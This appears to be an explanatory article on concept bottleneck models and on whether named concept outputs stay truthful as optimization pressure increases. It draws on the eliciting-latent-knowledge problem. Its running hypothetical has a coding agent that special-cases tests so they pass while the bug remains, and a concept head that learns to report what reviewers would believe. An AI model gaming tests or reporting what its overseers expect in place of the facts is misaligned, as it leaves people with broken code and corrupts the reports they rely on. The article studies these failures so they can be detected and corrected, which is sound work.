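# Whether named concept outputs stay truthful as optimization pressure increases

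## Concept layers and what it means for a named output to be true

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts a set of human-named properties, called concepts, such as "bone spur present" or "striped", and then computes its final answer from those predictions. People build such models so that a doctor, an engineer or an auditor can read the intermediate predictions and correct the wrong ones. An ordinary network goes straight from pixels or text to an answer, so it has no named predictions to inspect.

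Researchers used early versions around 2009 to recognize faces and animals, but mostly switched to ordinary networks when those proved more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the approach for modern networks, and it has since spread from images to software. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes language models that take a text and a list of questions with fixed answer options, and return only a probability for each option, which other programs then act on. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, point out that such a system is a concept bottleneck model, with the questions as its concepts and the developer's decision rule as its second step. One use of such a system is to decide whether an AI agent may take its next action.

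A concept layer is useful only if the output named "bone spur present" is high when there is a bone spur. Whether that remains true as optimization pressure increases depends a good deal on what the training optimizes for.

### From input to answer

In the knee X-ray system that Koh and colleagues built, the input x is an image. The concept head, g, turns the image into ten numbers called concept activations, one for each of ten concepts that radiologists use, such as narrowing of the joint space. The task head, f, receives only these activations and outputs a grade of arthritis from 0 to 3. The whole model is f(g(x)). It is called a "bottleneck" model because the image can influence the grade only through those ten numbers. A developer can easily build one from an existing network by resizing a layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training term that ties each unit to its concept.

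For a yes-or-no concept, the activation is usually a raw score, which a sigmoid function converts into a probability between 0 and 1. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes soft outputs, which pass on the probability unchanged, from hard outputs, which first round it to 0 or 1. Soft outputs preserve the concept head's uncertainty, but their decimals can also carry information that the named concept does not account for, which is called leakage. In some newer designs, each concept may have a vector of numbers. In the general form that *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) sets out, a scoring function computes the figures people read from these vectors, while the task head uses the vectors themselves. The answer can therefore be based on something different from what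 people see.

Training needs examples that carry both an answer y and a concept label c for every concept. The joint loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, adds up two kinds of error:

L = L_task( f(g(x)), y ) + λ · Σⱼ L_concept( gⱼ(x), cⱼ )

The weight λ sets how much the concept term counts relative to the task term. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) gives cross-entropy as the usual choice for the concept term. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the concept head assigned to the recorded label. If the head gives "present" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11 when the recorded label is "present" and about 2.30 when it is "absent", whatever the actual state of the knee.

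Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, the concept head learns from the images and concept labels, while the task head learns separately from the concept labels and receives the concept head's activations only when the model is in use. In sequential training, the concept head learns first, in the same way, and the task head then learns from its activations. In joint training, both parts learn at once on the loss above, so the task error also adjusts the concept head. The joint model approaches an ordinary network as λ goes to zero and the sequential model as λ goes to infinity.

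| Training scheme | Task head learns from | Does the task loss change the concept head? | Arthritis grade error (RMSE) | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | concept labels | no | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | activations of a finished concept head | no | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | activations of a concept head still in training | yes | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
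| Ordinary network | no concepts | – | 0.441 | 17.5% | – |

The figures come from Koh and colleagues, who compared the schemes on the X-rays and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing color for the birds. RMSE (root mean square error) is the typical size of an error on the grade scale. On X-rays, the training scheme makes little difference. On birds, joint training recovers most of the accuracy lost to the bottleneck, which Koh and colleagues attribute to its freedom to modify the concepts to improve task performance. The concept error gives no sign of such modification, as it is slightly lower than under the other two schemes. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) were less comfortable with that freedom, and concluded in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* that independent training might be the only scheme under which the concepts function as their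 names suggest.

### Interventions and probes

An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with a chosen one and recomputes the final answer. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) define an intervention on any set S of concepts as replacing each activation in S with its ground-truth value, leaving the others unchanged, and rerunning the task head. If the average task loss after the change minus the average loss before it is negative, the correction helped.

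Replacing predicted concepts with their correct values often improves the final prediction. When Koh and colleagues corrected two of the ten X-ray concepts, the error in the arthritis grade fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But an X-ray model trained jointly with a small λ (0.01) did slightly worse when they put in the correct values. Its task head evidently relied on activations that represented something other than the named concepts.

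An intervention changes an activation inside the model but not the knee itself. It can therefore show whether the task head uses the "bone spur" slot as expected, but not whether the original activation was right. Skirzyński and colleagues describe a different kind of intervention, in which the user edits the raw input, for example by drawing dots onto an image of skin, and the concept head should respond. This comes closer to testing whether the activation follows the fact.

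A researcher can study a network that has no concept head by fitting a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from the network's internal activations. Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to their ordinary networks and found them less accurate than a built-in concept layer. On birds, the average concept error was 9% for the probes and 3% for the concept layer. Both error rates look low partly because a typical bird concept is present only about one time in ten, so a classifier that always answered "absent" would be right about 90% of the time. The F1 score, which gives no credit for correct "absent" answers, was 0.77 for the probes and 0.92 for the concept layers. A probe also gives no obvious way to intervene on a concept, because finding a direction in the network that predicts the concept does not show how to change that concept alone. And because a probe learns from concept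 labels just as a concept head does, the same question arises about what its output denotes.

### The fact, the label and the activation

For example, a company might train a coding agent, a language model that edits software. When a user reports a bug, the agent writes a change and runs the program's tests. The agent has a concept head with an output named "the bug is fixed", and a task head uses this output's activation and a few others to decide whether to merge the change into the main code. To train the concept head, the company asked reviewers to mark whether each past change fixed its bug. The reviewers saw only the test report, which lists the tests that ran and the tests that passed. They did not read the change or run the program.

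"The bug is fixed" now refers to three different things. The fact is whether the reported fault still occurs when the program runs, the concept label is the reviewer's mark, and the concept activation is a number, such as 0.97. The fact and the label usually agree. They disagree when the agent has edited the test so that it passes whatever the program does, and the reviewer marks the bug as fixed although the fault remains. They also disagree when the repair is good but an unrelated test fails because a server timed out, and the reviewer marks the bug as not fixed.

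Real datasets have the same gap between fact and label. Each concept annotation in the bird photographs came from one crowdworker with no expertise in birds. To reduce the noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows had black wings in the data, every crow was labeled as having them. They acknowledge that this goes wrong where a part is hidden, or where males and females, or young and adult birds, look different. In the X-ray data, radiologists assessed most of the concepts only for patients who showed definite arthritis in at least one knee at some point. The dataset's users filled in "absent" for everyone else, so some of those labels are assumptions about knees that nobody had examined for that feature.

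Cases like these are fairly common. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed the ten datasets used most in work on concept bottleneck models and marked six as containing annotator errors or uncertainty. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces wrong concept labels to mistakes, disagreement over subjective properties and uneven expertise. Many developers now get concept labels from a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, instead of from a person. Debole and colleagues found that these labels can differ considerably from those of experts.

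The literature tends to call the recorded labels "ground truth", which blurs the distinction. In the X-ray interventions, for instance, the "true" values were mostly the readings of a single radiologist.

### What accuracy can and cannot establish

A concept output is truthful if it tracks the fact its name denotes, even where the labeler would be wrong. For the coding agent, the activation should be low when the agent has tampered with the test, even though the reviewer would label it "fixed". This definition assumes there is a fact to track. Some crowdworkers called a bird's belly red while others called it rufous, a reddish brown, and a borderline belly may have no correct answer.

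Developers usually check a concept head by its accuracy: how often its output agrees with the labels on examples held out from training. Let d be the share of cases in which the rounded activation disagrees with the label, e the share in which the label disagrees with the fact, and b the share in which both happen. For a yes-or-no concept, two disagreements cancel, so the share of cases in which the activation is false is

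d + e − 2b

A concept head's accuracy against human labels can differ from how often its output is true. Suppose reviewers mislabel 5 of every 100 changes, and the head matches their labels on 95. If the five mismatches are exactly the reviewers' mistakes, the head is right every time. If they are five other changes, it is wrong about ten. Its measured accuracy is 95% either way. A head that matches all 100 labels scores higher than the perfectly truthful head, even though it is wrong about the five changes the reviewers mislabeled. Accuracy against labels still limits the possible error, and the limits are tight when labels are nearly always right, but it is least informative about the cases that labelers get wrong.

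Correct labels would not be enough to show that a concept output is true either. Koh and colleagues note that a model that has learned a spurious correlation can still have high concept accuracy if the held-out examples are skewed. If no held-out change involves tampering, "all tests passed" and "the bug is fixed" may have the same label on every example, and a head that detects only whether the tests passed would then get a perfect score on both. The bird data allow a similar shortcut. Since every bird of a species has the same concept labels, a head could recognize the species and output the matching wing color without relying on the wing. Margeloiu and colleagues looked for something like this with saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image influenced an output. For concepts that the models had predicted correctly, they found that the map for "leg color" did not pick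 out the leg and the map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird. They also suspected that saliency methods might be ill-suited to these models, so these results are little more than a reason for doubt.

Measuring truthfulness directly requires knowing the facts independently of the labeler. Skirzyński and colleagues generate their own data with a program that draws cartoon robots from a list of body parts, so they know whether a robot has knees before anyone labels the picture, and they can vary the quality of the labels separately. In one of their results, the concept heads detected knees no better than chance. A false output can therefore occur because a concept head cannot detect the feature, and not only because training has drawn it towards something else. Stronger training may fix the first problem while making the second worse.

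### Three pressures on the activation

Optimization pressure is how strongly training or selection pushes a system towards a measured objective. It can affect a concept activation through the labels, the task and the concept score itself.

Fitting the labels pulls the activation towards the reviewer's answer even when that answer is wrong, so "the bug is fixed" can come out high for a change that merely disabled the test. Training the task head to reproduce past merge decisions pulls the activation towards anything that helps predict them, such as the size of the change or the seniority of the person who requested it, even if it has no bearing on the bug. Rewarding the agent for a high activation pushes the activation up by any means training finds, and repairing the bug is only one of them. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was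 meant to measure once someone optimizes it.

The pressures also apply under different conditions. Label fitting applies under all three training schemes. The task loss changes the concept head only when the developer trains the two parts jointly or later fine-tunes the whole network. Optimizing the score can make concept outputs less truthful even when the concept head is frozen, because the agent may learn to write changes unlike any a reviewer marked.

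## How a concept head learns its labelers' mistakes

What label fitting does to a concept head's output follows from the loss. Take one kind of input, x, and let q be the probability that a labeler marks the concept "present" on such an input. If the head outputs the probability p, its expected cross-entropy is

−q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p)

The slope of this expression with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q. The loss is therefore lowest when p equals q, the probability of the label given the input, and the expression contains no term for the fact itself.

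The fact matters only through its influence on the labeler. Let r be the probability that the concept is really present in such an input, u the chance that the labeler marks an absent concept "present", and v the chance that the labeler misses a present one. Then

q = r(1 − v) + (1 − r)u

If the labeler never errs, q equals r. Otherwise q and r usually differ, and u and v may be much larger for some kinds of input than for others.

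More training data gives the head a better estimate of q. More capacity lets it distinguish more kinds of input and learn a separate q for each. Both bring the output closer to q without bringing q closer to r.

### A thousand changes

Suppose the company with the coding agent trains its concept head on 1,000 past changes. Of these, 600 fix the bug and 300 fail the tests. The other 100 pass by special-casing the tests. Their code recognizes the exact inputs the tests use and returns the expected answers, but the bug remains for all other inputs. The reviewers see only the test report, so they mark all 100 of these changes "fixed".

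Compare two heads. One outputs 0.99 whenever the tests pass and 0.01 otherwise. The other outputs 0.99 only when the bug is really gone.

| Head | Matches the label | Right about the bug | Average cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High whenever the tests pass | 1,000 changes | 900 changes | 0.01 |
| High only when the bug is gone | 900 changes | 1,000 changes | 0.47 |

The truthful head has a loss about 47 times as high, so training moves away from it. With 10,000 changes in the same proportions, the best-fitting head would be wrong about 1,000 of them. (The literature on eliciting latent knowledge calls a component that has learned to give the labeler's answer a human simulator.)

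The result changes if the reviewers sometimes notice the trick. Say they catch 20 of the 100 special-cased changes, and nothing in the input shows which 20. The best output for all 100 is then 0.8, which still rounds to "fixed". If they catch 60, the best output is 0.4, and the head is right about all 100, including the 40 that the reviewers got wrong. So a head can be more truthful than its labelers, as long as the labelers are right more often than not on each kind of input the head can distinguish.

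Capacity helps in that second case. A head too small to distinguish special-casing from a real repair would treat all 700 passing changes as one group. Since 640 of them are labeled "fixed", it would output 0.91 for every one.

### When errors cancel

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) derives a general condition under which wrong labels do no harm. In these models, the developer freezes a pretrained network, called the backbone, and fits only a small concept head to the backbone's internal activations, f(x).

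Write c* for the fact, c̃ for the label and ĉ for the head's output. With cross-entropy and a linear head, the slope of the loss on one example is the difference between output and label, multiplied by the backbone activations. Once training on the labels has reached its optimum, the average slope is zero:

E[ (ĉ − c̃) · f(x) ] = 0

The developer would have preferred to minimize the loss against the facts, whose slope at the same weights is E[ (ĉ − c*) · f(x) ]. Adding and subtracting c̃ splits this into the expression above, which is zero, and a remainder:

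E[ (c̃ − c*) · f(x) ]

So the head is also optimal for the facts only if the label error, multiplied by each backbone activation, averages to zero. This happens when the labels are right, or when their errors are unrelated to anything the backbone represents. In the coding example, suppose one backbone activation is 1 for special-cased changes and 0 for all others. The label error is also 1 on those 100 changes and 0 elsewhere, so the product averages 0.1. A lower weight on that activation would make the head more truthful, but it would not reduce the loss that the company minimizes.

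Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude that random mistakes can cancel out. For yes-or-no labels, they cancel out in the decisions but not in the probabilities. If 25% of the labels flip at random, the output that best fits them is 0.75 where the concept is present and 0.25 where it is absent. A threshold of 0.5 still gives the right answer in both cases. But the outputs should have been 1 and 0, and a program that merges changes only when the output is above 0.9 would merge nothing.

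Random flips do not strictly meet the condition either. The label error averages −0.25 where the concept is present and +0.25 where it is absent, so it correlates with any activation that carries the concept. Schmalwasser and colleagues report no correlations for randomly flipped labels beyond the false positives expected from so many tests. That result is hard to reconcile with these averages unless each activation carried the concepts only weakly. Their condition holds exactly for numerical labels whose noise averages zero on every kind of input.

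Random errors also take a lot of data to cancel out. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, randomly flipping 40% of the labels on the bird photographs cut concept accuracy from 96.5% to 85.4% and species accuracy from 74.3% to 4.0%. Much of the drop in species accuracy came from the task head, which had also learned from flipped labels. Even with every concept corrected by hand, it reached only 53.1%.

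About 23% of the concepts accounted for most of the lost accuracy. Their average accuracy was 39.6%, while the others stayed at 98.6%. Rare concepts are vulnerable because wrong "present" labels can outnumber correct ones. If a concept is present in 10% of images and 40% of labels flip, 42% of the images are labeled "present", and only one in seven of those labels is right. The study also gave the rarer label more weight in the loss. If that weighting fully balances the two answers, the head's output exceeds one half when q exceeds 0.42. For an absent concept q is 0.40, so a small error in estimating it could make the head report the concept in almost every image. This may be why some concepts had accuracy below 50%.

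### Testing heads against known facts

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) introduced a synthetic dataset called Elements. A program draws simple objects and sets each one's color, brightness, size, shape, texture and position, so researchers know what the pictures contain without a labeler. Schmalwasser and colleagues used pictures of single objects, such as a red striped square, with color, shape and texture as the concepts. The final task was to name the object's class, which guessing would get right one time in 36.

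Concept heads were trained on labels from four sources. The first was the true labels with 25% flipped at random. The second and third were CLIP and DINOv3, image models with matching text encoders, which score how similar a picture is to a phrase such as "striped". The fourth was Grounding DINO, a detector that draws a box around anything matching a phrase, giving a yes-or-no label.

They then computed the final answer both with a task head trained on the concept activations and with a fixed rule that maps the true concepts to the right class. Under the rule, red, striped and square always give the class "red striped square". The rule is not trained, so it cannot adapt to activations that represent something other than the concepts they are named after.

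| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy against the training labels | Concept accuracy against the facts | Trained task head | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% flipped | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The head trained on randomly flipped labels was right about the facts 98% of the time. It matched its training labels 75% of the time, which is what a perfectly truthful head would score when a quarter of the labels are wrong. The heads trained on CLIP and DINOv3 labels matched their labels more often but were right about the facts much less often. A developer who had only the labels would have ranked the three heads in nearly the reverse order of their accuracy on the facts.

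None of this showed in the accuracy of the trained task head, which was at least 0.99 in every row. The head can predict the class from whatever information the activations carry, and Schmalwasser and colleagues found that even random projections of the backbone activations support accurate final answers.

In the Grounding DINO row, the concepts are 85% accurate but the rule that uses them is barely better than guessing, probably because each concept is absent from most pictures. Suppose the objects come in four colors, three shapes and three textures, which would give 36 classes. Each picture then shows three of the ten concepts. A head that never reports any concept is right in 70% of its judgments, but the rule can't use its output to tell objects apart. Grounding DINO behaved somewhat like this, labeling "triangle" and "blue" perfectly but struggling to detect the other concepts at all.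 Accuracy averages over all the judgments, most of which are easy, while the rule needs the color, shape and texture all to be right.

The reverse can happen too. With DINOv3 labels, the concepts were only 58% accurate, but the rule was right 78% of the time. Presumably many activations were on the wrong side of the threshold, but the correct color still scored higher than the others. Neither figure alone is enough to show that an output is truthful.

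Schmalwasser and colleagues also measured how strongly each labeler's errors correlated with the backbone activations. The average correlations were similar, at 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. By this measure Grounding DINO would be the best of the three, but its labels produced by far the worst result under the fixed rule. The measure doesn't account for the size of the errors, and computing it requires the true concepts, which most developers lack.

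These labelers learned mainly from natural images, and geometric shapes on a white background are unlike most of their training data, so their error rates on Elements are a poor guide to their error rates on photographs. But the errors of all three again correlated with the backbone activations on the bird photographs, so the systematic pattern is not limited to drawings.

### Correct labels on the wrong inputs

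A concept head trained on perfect labels can still make mistakes if its later inputs differ from the labeled examples. Researchers call this covariate shift when the concept keeps its meaning but the mix of inputs is different. For example, a head trained on changes written by people may be used to evaluate changes written by an agent.

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on Elements by training heads on several kinds of correctly labeled images and then applying them to the single-object pictures. When the training images came from the task itself, the concepts and the fixed rule were both right every time. When the training images were abstract patterns that shared only the named property, such as stripes, concept accuracy was 98% on images like the training ones and 77% on the task. The fixed rule's score fell to 0.21, while the trained task head still scored 1.00.

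Under a milder shift, with training images of several objects that all shared the concept, concept accuracy on the task fell to 0.70 but the fixed rule still scored 0.99. This head's weights pointed in almost the same direction as those of a head trained on the task images, so it had probably learned the right feature with the wrong cut-off. A developer could correct the cut-off with a few labeled examples from the task. The head trained on abstract patterns had learned a substantially different direction.

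Schmalwasser and colleagues use a known bound to estimate the danger in advance:

error on the task ≤ error on the training images + ½d + sampling term + λ

Here d measures how different the two sets of images are. To estimate it, the developer trains a classifier to tell the sets apart from their backbone activations and computes 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the classifier's error rate. The result ranges from zero, when the classifier can only guess (ε = 0.5), to 2, when it is always right and the bound allows any error. The last term, λ, is the combined error of the best single head on both sets, which Schmalwasser and colleagues assume is negligible. Estimating d requires no concept labels for the task images. The estimate correlated with the actual loss of accuracy at above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 in a comparison of the bird photographs with a general collection of labeled images.

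### Labels from models and labels from people

The error rate of model-supplied labels depends heavily on the images. Debole and colleagues compared the labels of three models with reference labels, which they call expert annotations, on three datasets: Shapes3d (computer-generated scenes, 42 concepts), CelebA (celebrity faces, 39 concepts), and the bird photographs (112 concepts). Precision is the share of a model's "present" labels that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's "present" labels that the model also gives.

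| Labeler | Shapes3d (precision / recall) | CelebA (precision / recall) | Birds (precision / recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Debole and colleagues asked LLaVA, a language model that also takes images, about each concept in turn. They suggest that Shapes3d had the worst results because its synthetic scenes are unlike the images these models learned from. They thought larger models might do better but did not test them, because labeling whole datasets with them costs much more.

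The reference labels are more reliable for Shapes3d than for the birds. The Shapes3d labels follow from how the scenes were made, so a model that disagrees with them is wrong. The bird labels describe a typical member of each species, so a model can agree with them and still be wrong about the bird in the photograph. The prompt for LLaVA made this more likely because it named the class before asking about the concept, so LLaVA could answer from what it had learned about the species without using the photograph. The procedure also biased LLaVA's labels toward "absent", because Debole and colleagues recorded that answer whenever LLaVA twice failed to give a clear yes or no.

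On CelebA, every model predicted the celebrity's gender with an F1 score of at least 0.95, so the final answers gave little indication of poor concept labels. Debole and colleagues scored the concepts by the area under the ROC curve, which suits rare concepts better than accuracy does. It is the chance that an input with the concept gets a higher activation than an input without it. The model trained on the reference labels scored 0.75, and the four trained on model-supplied labels scored between 0.32 and 0.51. Guessing should give 0.5, and a lower score means that a head ranks its inputs backwards. It would be odd for so many heads to do that, so the gap between the two groups is more informative than the scores themselves.

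People make systematic errors too. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Luccioni and Rolnick, which found wrong labels on 12% of the animal images in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard image collection. In some classes, over 90% of the images had wrong labels. These labels are for whole animals, and Penaloza and colleagues expect concept labels to be worse. A 12% error rate would be fairly harmless if the errors were spread evenly, but in a class where 90% of the labels are wrong, the output that best fits the labels is the wrong answer, however many images the developer adds.

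Developers can also introduce errors after the labelers have finished. A common training technique crops images at random while keeping their labels. If the crop removes a bird's beak, the label may still be "orange beak", and the head can fit that label only by inferring the beak from the rest of the bird. Because these errors depend on what the image shows, they do not average out.

### What the corrections assume

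If the labelers' error rates are known, the developer can solve the earlier formula for the fact:

r = (q − u) / (1 − u − v)

For 25% random flips, the formula correctly turns an output of 0.75 into (0.75 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 1. But it assumes that the error rates are the same for every kind of input. The coding agent's reviewers wrongly passed 100 of the 400 changes that did not fix the bug, so on average u is 0.25 and v is 0. For special-cased changes, where q is 1, the formula gives 0.75 / 0.75 = 1, which still means "fixed". For changes that visibly fail, where q is 0, it gives −0.33, an impossible probability, which shows that the errors are not evenly spread. Using the true rate for changes that pass the tests does not help, because u is then 1 and the denominator is zero. The reviewers mark such changes "fixed" whether or not the bug is gone, so no formula can recover the truth from their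 marks.

Penaloza and colleagues change the loss. During training, their method samples an answer from the head's probabilities and moves the weights towards the label only if the answer differs from it. On average, this multiplies the usual cross-entropy push by the probability that the head's answer differs from the label. A head that already gives the label a probability of 0.9 gets a push of 0.01 instead of 0.1, so training pushes it less towards overconfidence. The method did better than cross-entropy on three datasets, both with and without added noise.

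It assumes that the recorded labels are better than the head's own guesses, especially early in training, and the analysis also assumes that the task labels are correct. The first assumption doesn't require every label to be right, but it fails for special-casing. All of those changes are labeled "fixed", so every disagreement pushes the activation up. The head still reaches the reviewers' answer, but more slowly.

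*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes two other remedies. The first, sharpness-aware minimization, searches for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights shift slightly. This limits the influence of labels that the network can fit only with finely tuned weights. With 20% random label noise on the bird dataset, it raised concept accuracy from 91.6% to 92.5% and species accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2%. The method works to the extent that wrong labels are harder to fit than right ones, so it would probably do little to correct the mistakes of reviewers who approve every change that passes the tests, because their labels are very easy to fit.

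The second remedy is to have a person correct the concepts about which the head is least certain. At 20% noise, five such corrections per image raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 71.2%, compared with 56.2% when the five concepts were picked at random. This large gain depends on the person knowing the right values and the head being uncertain where it is wrong. The study lists well-calibrated uncertainty as an assumption that may fail when data are scarce or unbalanced. Consistent errors violate this assumption even when data are plentiful. A head that has learned to output 0.99 for special-cased changes is as confident about them as about real repairs, so those outputs would be among the last that anyone checked.

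Correcting a consistent error therefore takes information that the original labelers did not have. The company could rerun the program for a random 200 of the 1,000 changes, relabel those changes according to the results, and train on them alone. About 20 of them would be special-cased, all correctly labeled, so the best-fitting head would be the truthful one, provided that its input includes the code and that 20 examples are enough to learn the difference. If the company also kept the other 800 changes in the training data with their old labels, about 80 of the 100 special-cased changes would still be labeled "fixed", and the best output for special-cased changes would be about 0.8.

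## Reporting the truth or predicting the labeler when both fit the data

Suppose the coding company removes all its wrong labels by discarding the 100 special-cased changes and keeping the other 900. The head that is high whenever the tests pass and the head that is high only when the bug is gone now give the same output on every remaining example, so they have the same loss. Their outputs will differ the next time the agent special-cases a test.

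Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the general form of this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center.

### The guarded diamond

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. A neural network called the predictor takes the current camera footage and a possible sequence of actions by the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. A search procedure tries many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. But footage can also look good because someone has stolen the diamond and tampered with the camera. To predict such footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. In this sense it has knowledge of the tampering, which is latent because the footage doesn't show it.

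To extract this knowledge, developers could add a second output head, called a reporter, that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on simple scenes, where people know what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly in scenes that nobody can follow. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce.

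The direct translator answers from what the predictor represents about the diamond. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator searches those points for the diamond and outputs its location, such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would conclude.

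Write z for the predictor's internal state in some scene, T(z) for the direct translator's answer, o(z) for what the labeler gets to see, and B(o(z)) for what the labeler then believes. If the predictor and the labeler are both right about every training scene, then

T(z) = B(o(z)) for every training scene

and any loss that depends only on the answers is the same for both reporters. They differ in scenes that would fool the labeler, which the training data leave out. In the coding example, o(z) is the test report.

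Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into a theorem. They assume that the evaluator who scores a model's answers makes no mistakes during training but would make some under other conditions, and that the training method doesn't favor any one of the models that perform optimally in training. The method may then produce a model that gives the evaluator's best guess instead of its own. In their example, which is also about code, an engineer labels snippets correctly, and a model trained on the labels could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to notice.

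The theorem shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how likely it is. It also depends heavily on the assumption that training is "indifferent" between solutions that fit the data equally well. Real training methods find some solutions more easily than others, and that bias might favor the direct translator. The theorem does rule out a guarantee based only on how the model behaves in training. A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator's labels are wrong in a pattern the model can learn, every optimal model gives the evaluator's answer, as with the special-cased changes.

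### A concept head as a reporter

A concept head is a reporter with a fixed list of questions. The company's head reads the coding agent's internal activations, much as the reporter reads the predictor's, and learns from people's judgments of whether a change fixed the bug. But the two cases differ in ways that affect which solution training is likely to find.

The vault's predictor has to represent tampering to predict well, but a network with a concept head may not need to represent the fact in question. An image network trained only on bird labels could easily lack a feature for anything those labels don't require, and then there is no knowledge to elicit. Friedl and colleagues distinguish honest answers, which give the most probable value according to the model's representation of the world, from truthful answers, which match the world. They prove that, in suitable environments, the two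 coincide for a sufficiently capable model with enough information. If the model lacks that capability or information, even a perfect direct translator can give false answers.

Concept heads are also often linear, so the score is a weighted sum of activations, w·h + b. A linear head can't reconstruct a person's reasoning by itself. It can predict the labeler only if some weighted sum of activations already tracks the labeler's conclusion. That is likely for reviewers who see only a test report, since a coding agent that runs the tests will almost certainly represent whether they passed. It is less likely for a radiologist, whose mistakes may not correspond to any feature of the network. The direct translator also works only if some weighted sum of activations tracks the fact.

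If a developer trains a network and its concept head together from the start, the concept loss shapes the network's representation. The network may then learn a feature for "the tests passed" and none for "the code special-cases the tests", because none of the 900 labels depends on the difference. If the network is instead frozen after learning from other data, the head has a chance of finding a feature for the special-casing. Christiano and colleagues require the predictor to remain about as accurate as it would be without the reporter, so its training continues to favor representing tampering.

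### What could decide between them

When two heads fit the labels equally well, a developer can add a penalty to separate them:

J = loss on the labels + β · cost of the head

The penalty might measure the head's complexity or its computing time. If the losses are equal, the objective favors the head with the smaller penalty for any positive β. Common techniques such as weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights during training, act as mild penalties of this kind.

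Simplicity may favor the direct translator less as predictors grow. The direct translator needs to specify only how the predictor represents a few human concepts, while the human simulator needs a model of human reasoning. That model stays the same size as predictors grow, but the translation may get longer. If a predictor represents a room as atoms, for example, finding the number of people in it takes a longer translation than if it represents whole objects. *ELK Proposal*, a response to this work, likewise suggests that direct translation probably becomes more demanding as the predictor becomes more sophisticated, while the demands of simulating a human stay fixed. For a single concept, simulation can be simple from the start. Imitating the company's reviewers, for example, takes one feature, whether the tests passed.

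Limiting computing time makes training more likely to produce the direct translator. The predictor has already computed what happened to the diamond, so the direct translator can look up the result, whereas the human simulator has to reason from the footage. This advantage disappears if the training scenes are so easy that simulating the human's reasoning takes little time. Christiano and colleagues found this approach more promising than penalizing complexity, because they couldn't rule out a set of scenes hard enough to keep the direct translator faster. Limiting computing time does little for a linear head, which takes the same time to compute whatever it has learned.

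With a linear head, the size of the relevant activations may matter more. Suppose one of the coding agent's activations is +3 when the tests pass and −3 otherwise, and another is +1 when the bug is gone and −1 otherwise. The two always have the same sign on the 900 changes. If we ignore the constant b and start training from zero weights, the first weight grows three times as fast as the second, so the weights are 3c and c for some positive c. A real repair scores 3c·3 + c·1 = 10c, and a special-cased change scores 3c·3 − c·1 = 8c. When the head outputs 0.99 for real repairs, it outputs about 0.98 for special-cased changes. If the activation sizes were swapped, training on the same labels would produce a head that scores special-cased changes at −8c and is right about them.

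Correct labels on hard cases favor the truthful head directly. One special-cased change labeled "not fixed" adds 4.6 to the total loss of the head that follows the tests and 0.01 to the truthful head's. Such labels are hard to get. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people and then supply the answers. If the camera software has 100 weaknesses, the operator might exploit number 9 while an observer checks for numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing. The coding company could similarly pay engineers to write special-cased changes and label them.

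Such labels rule out a head that predicts the ordinary reviewer. A head that predicts an ideal reviewer, who checks for all 100 known tricks, would still match every label and fail only on tricks nobody knows about. AI assistants might help people discover more of these tricks. Christiano and colleagues object that training could give a predictor knowledge that people couldn't acquire with a similar amount of computing, even with such help. But a head that matched the ideal reviewer would be a large improvement for a company whose reviewers currently read only the test report.

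### Possible failures and likely ones

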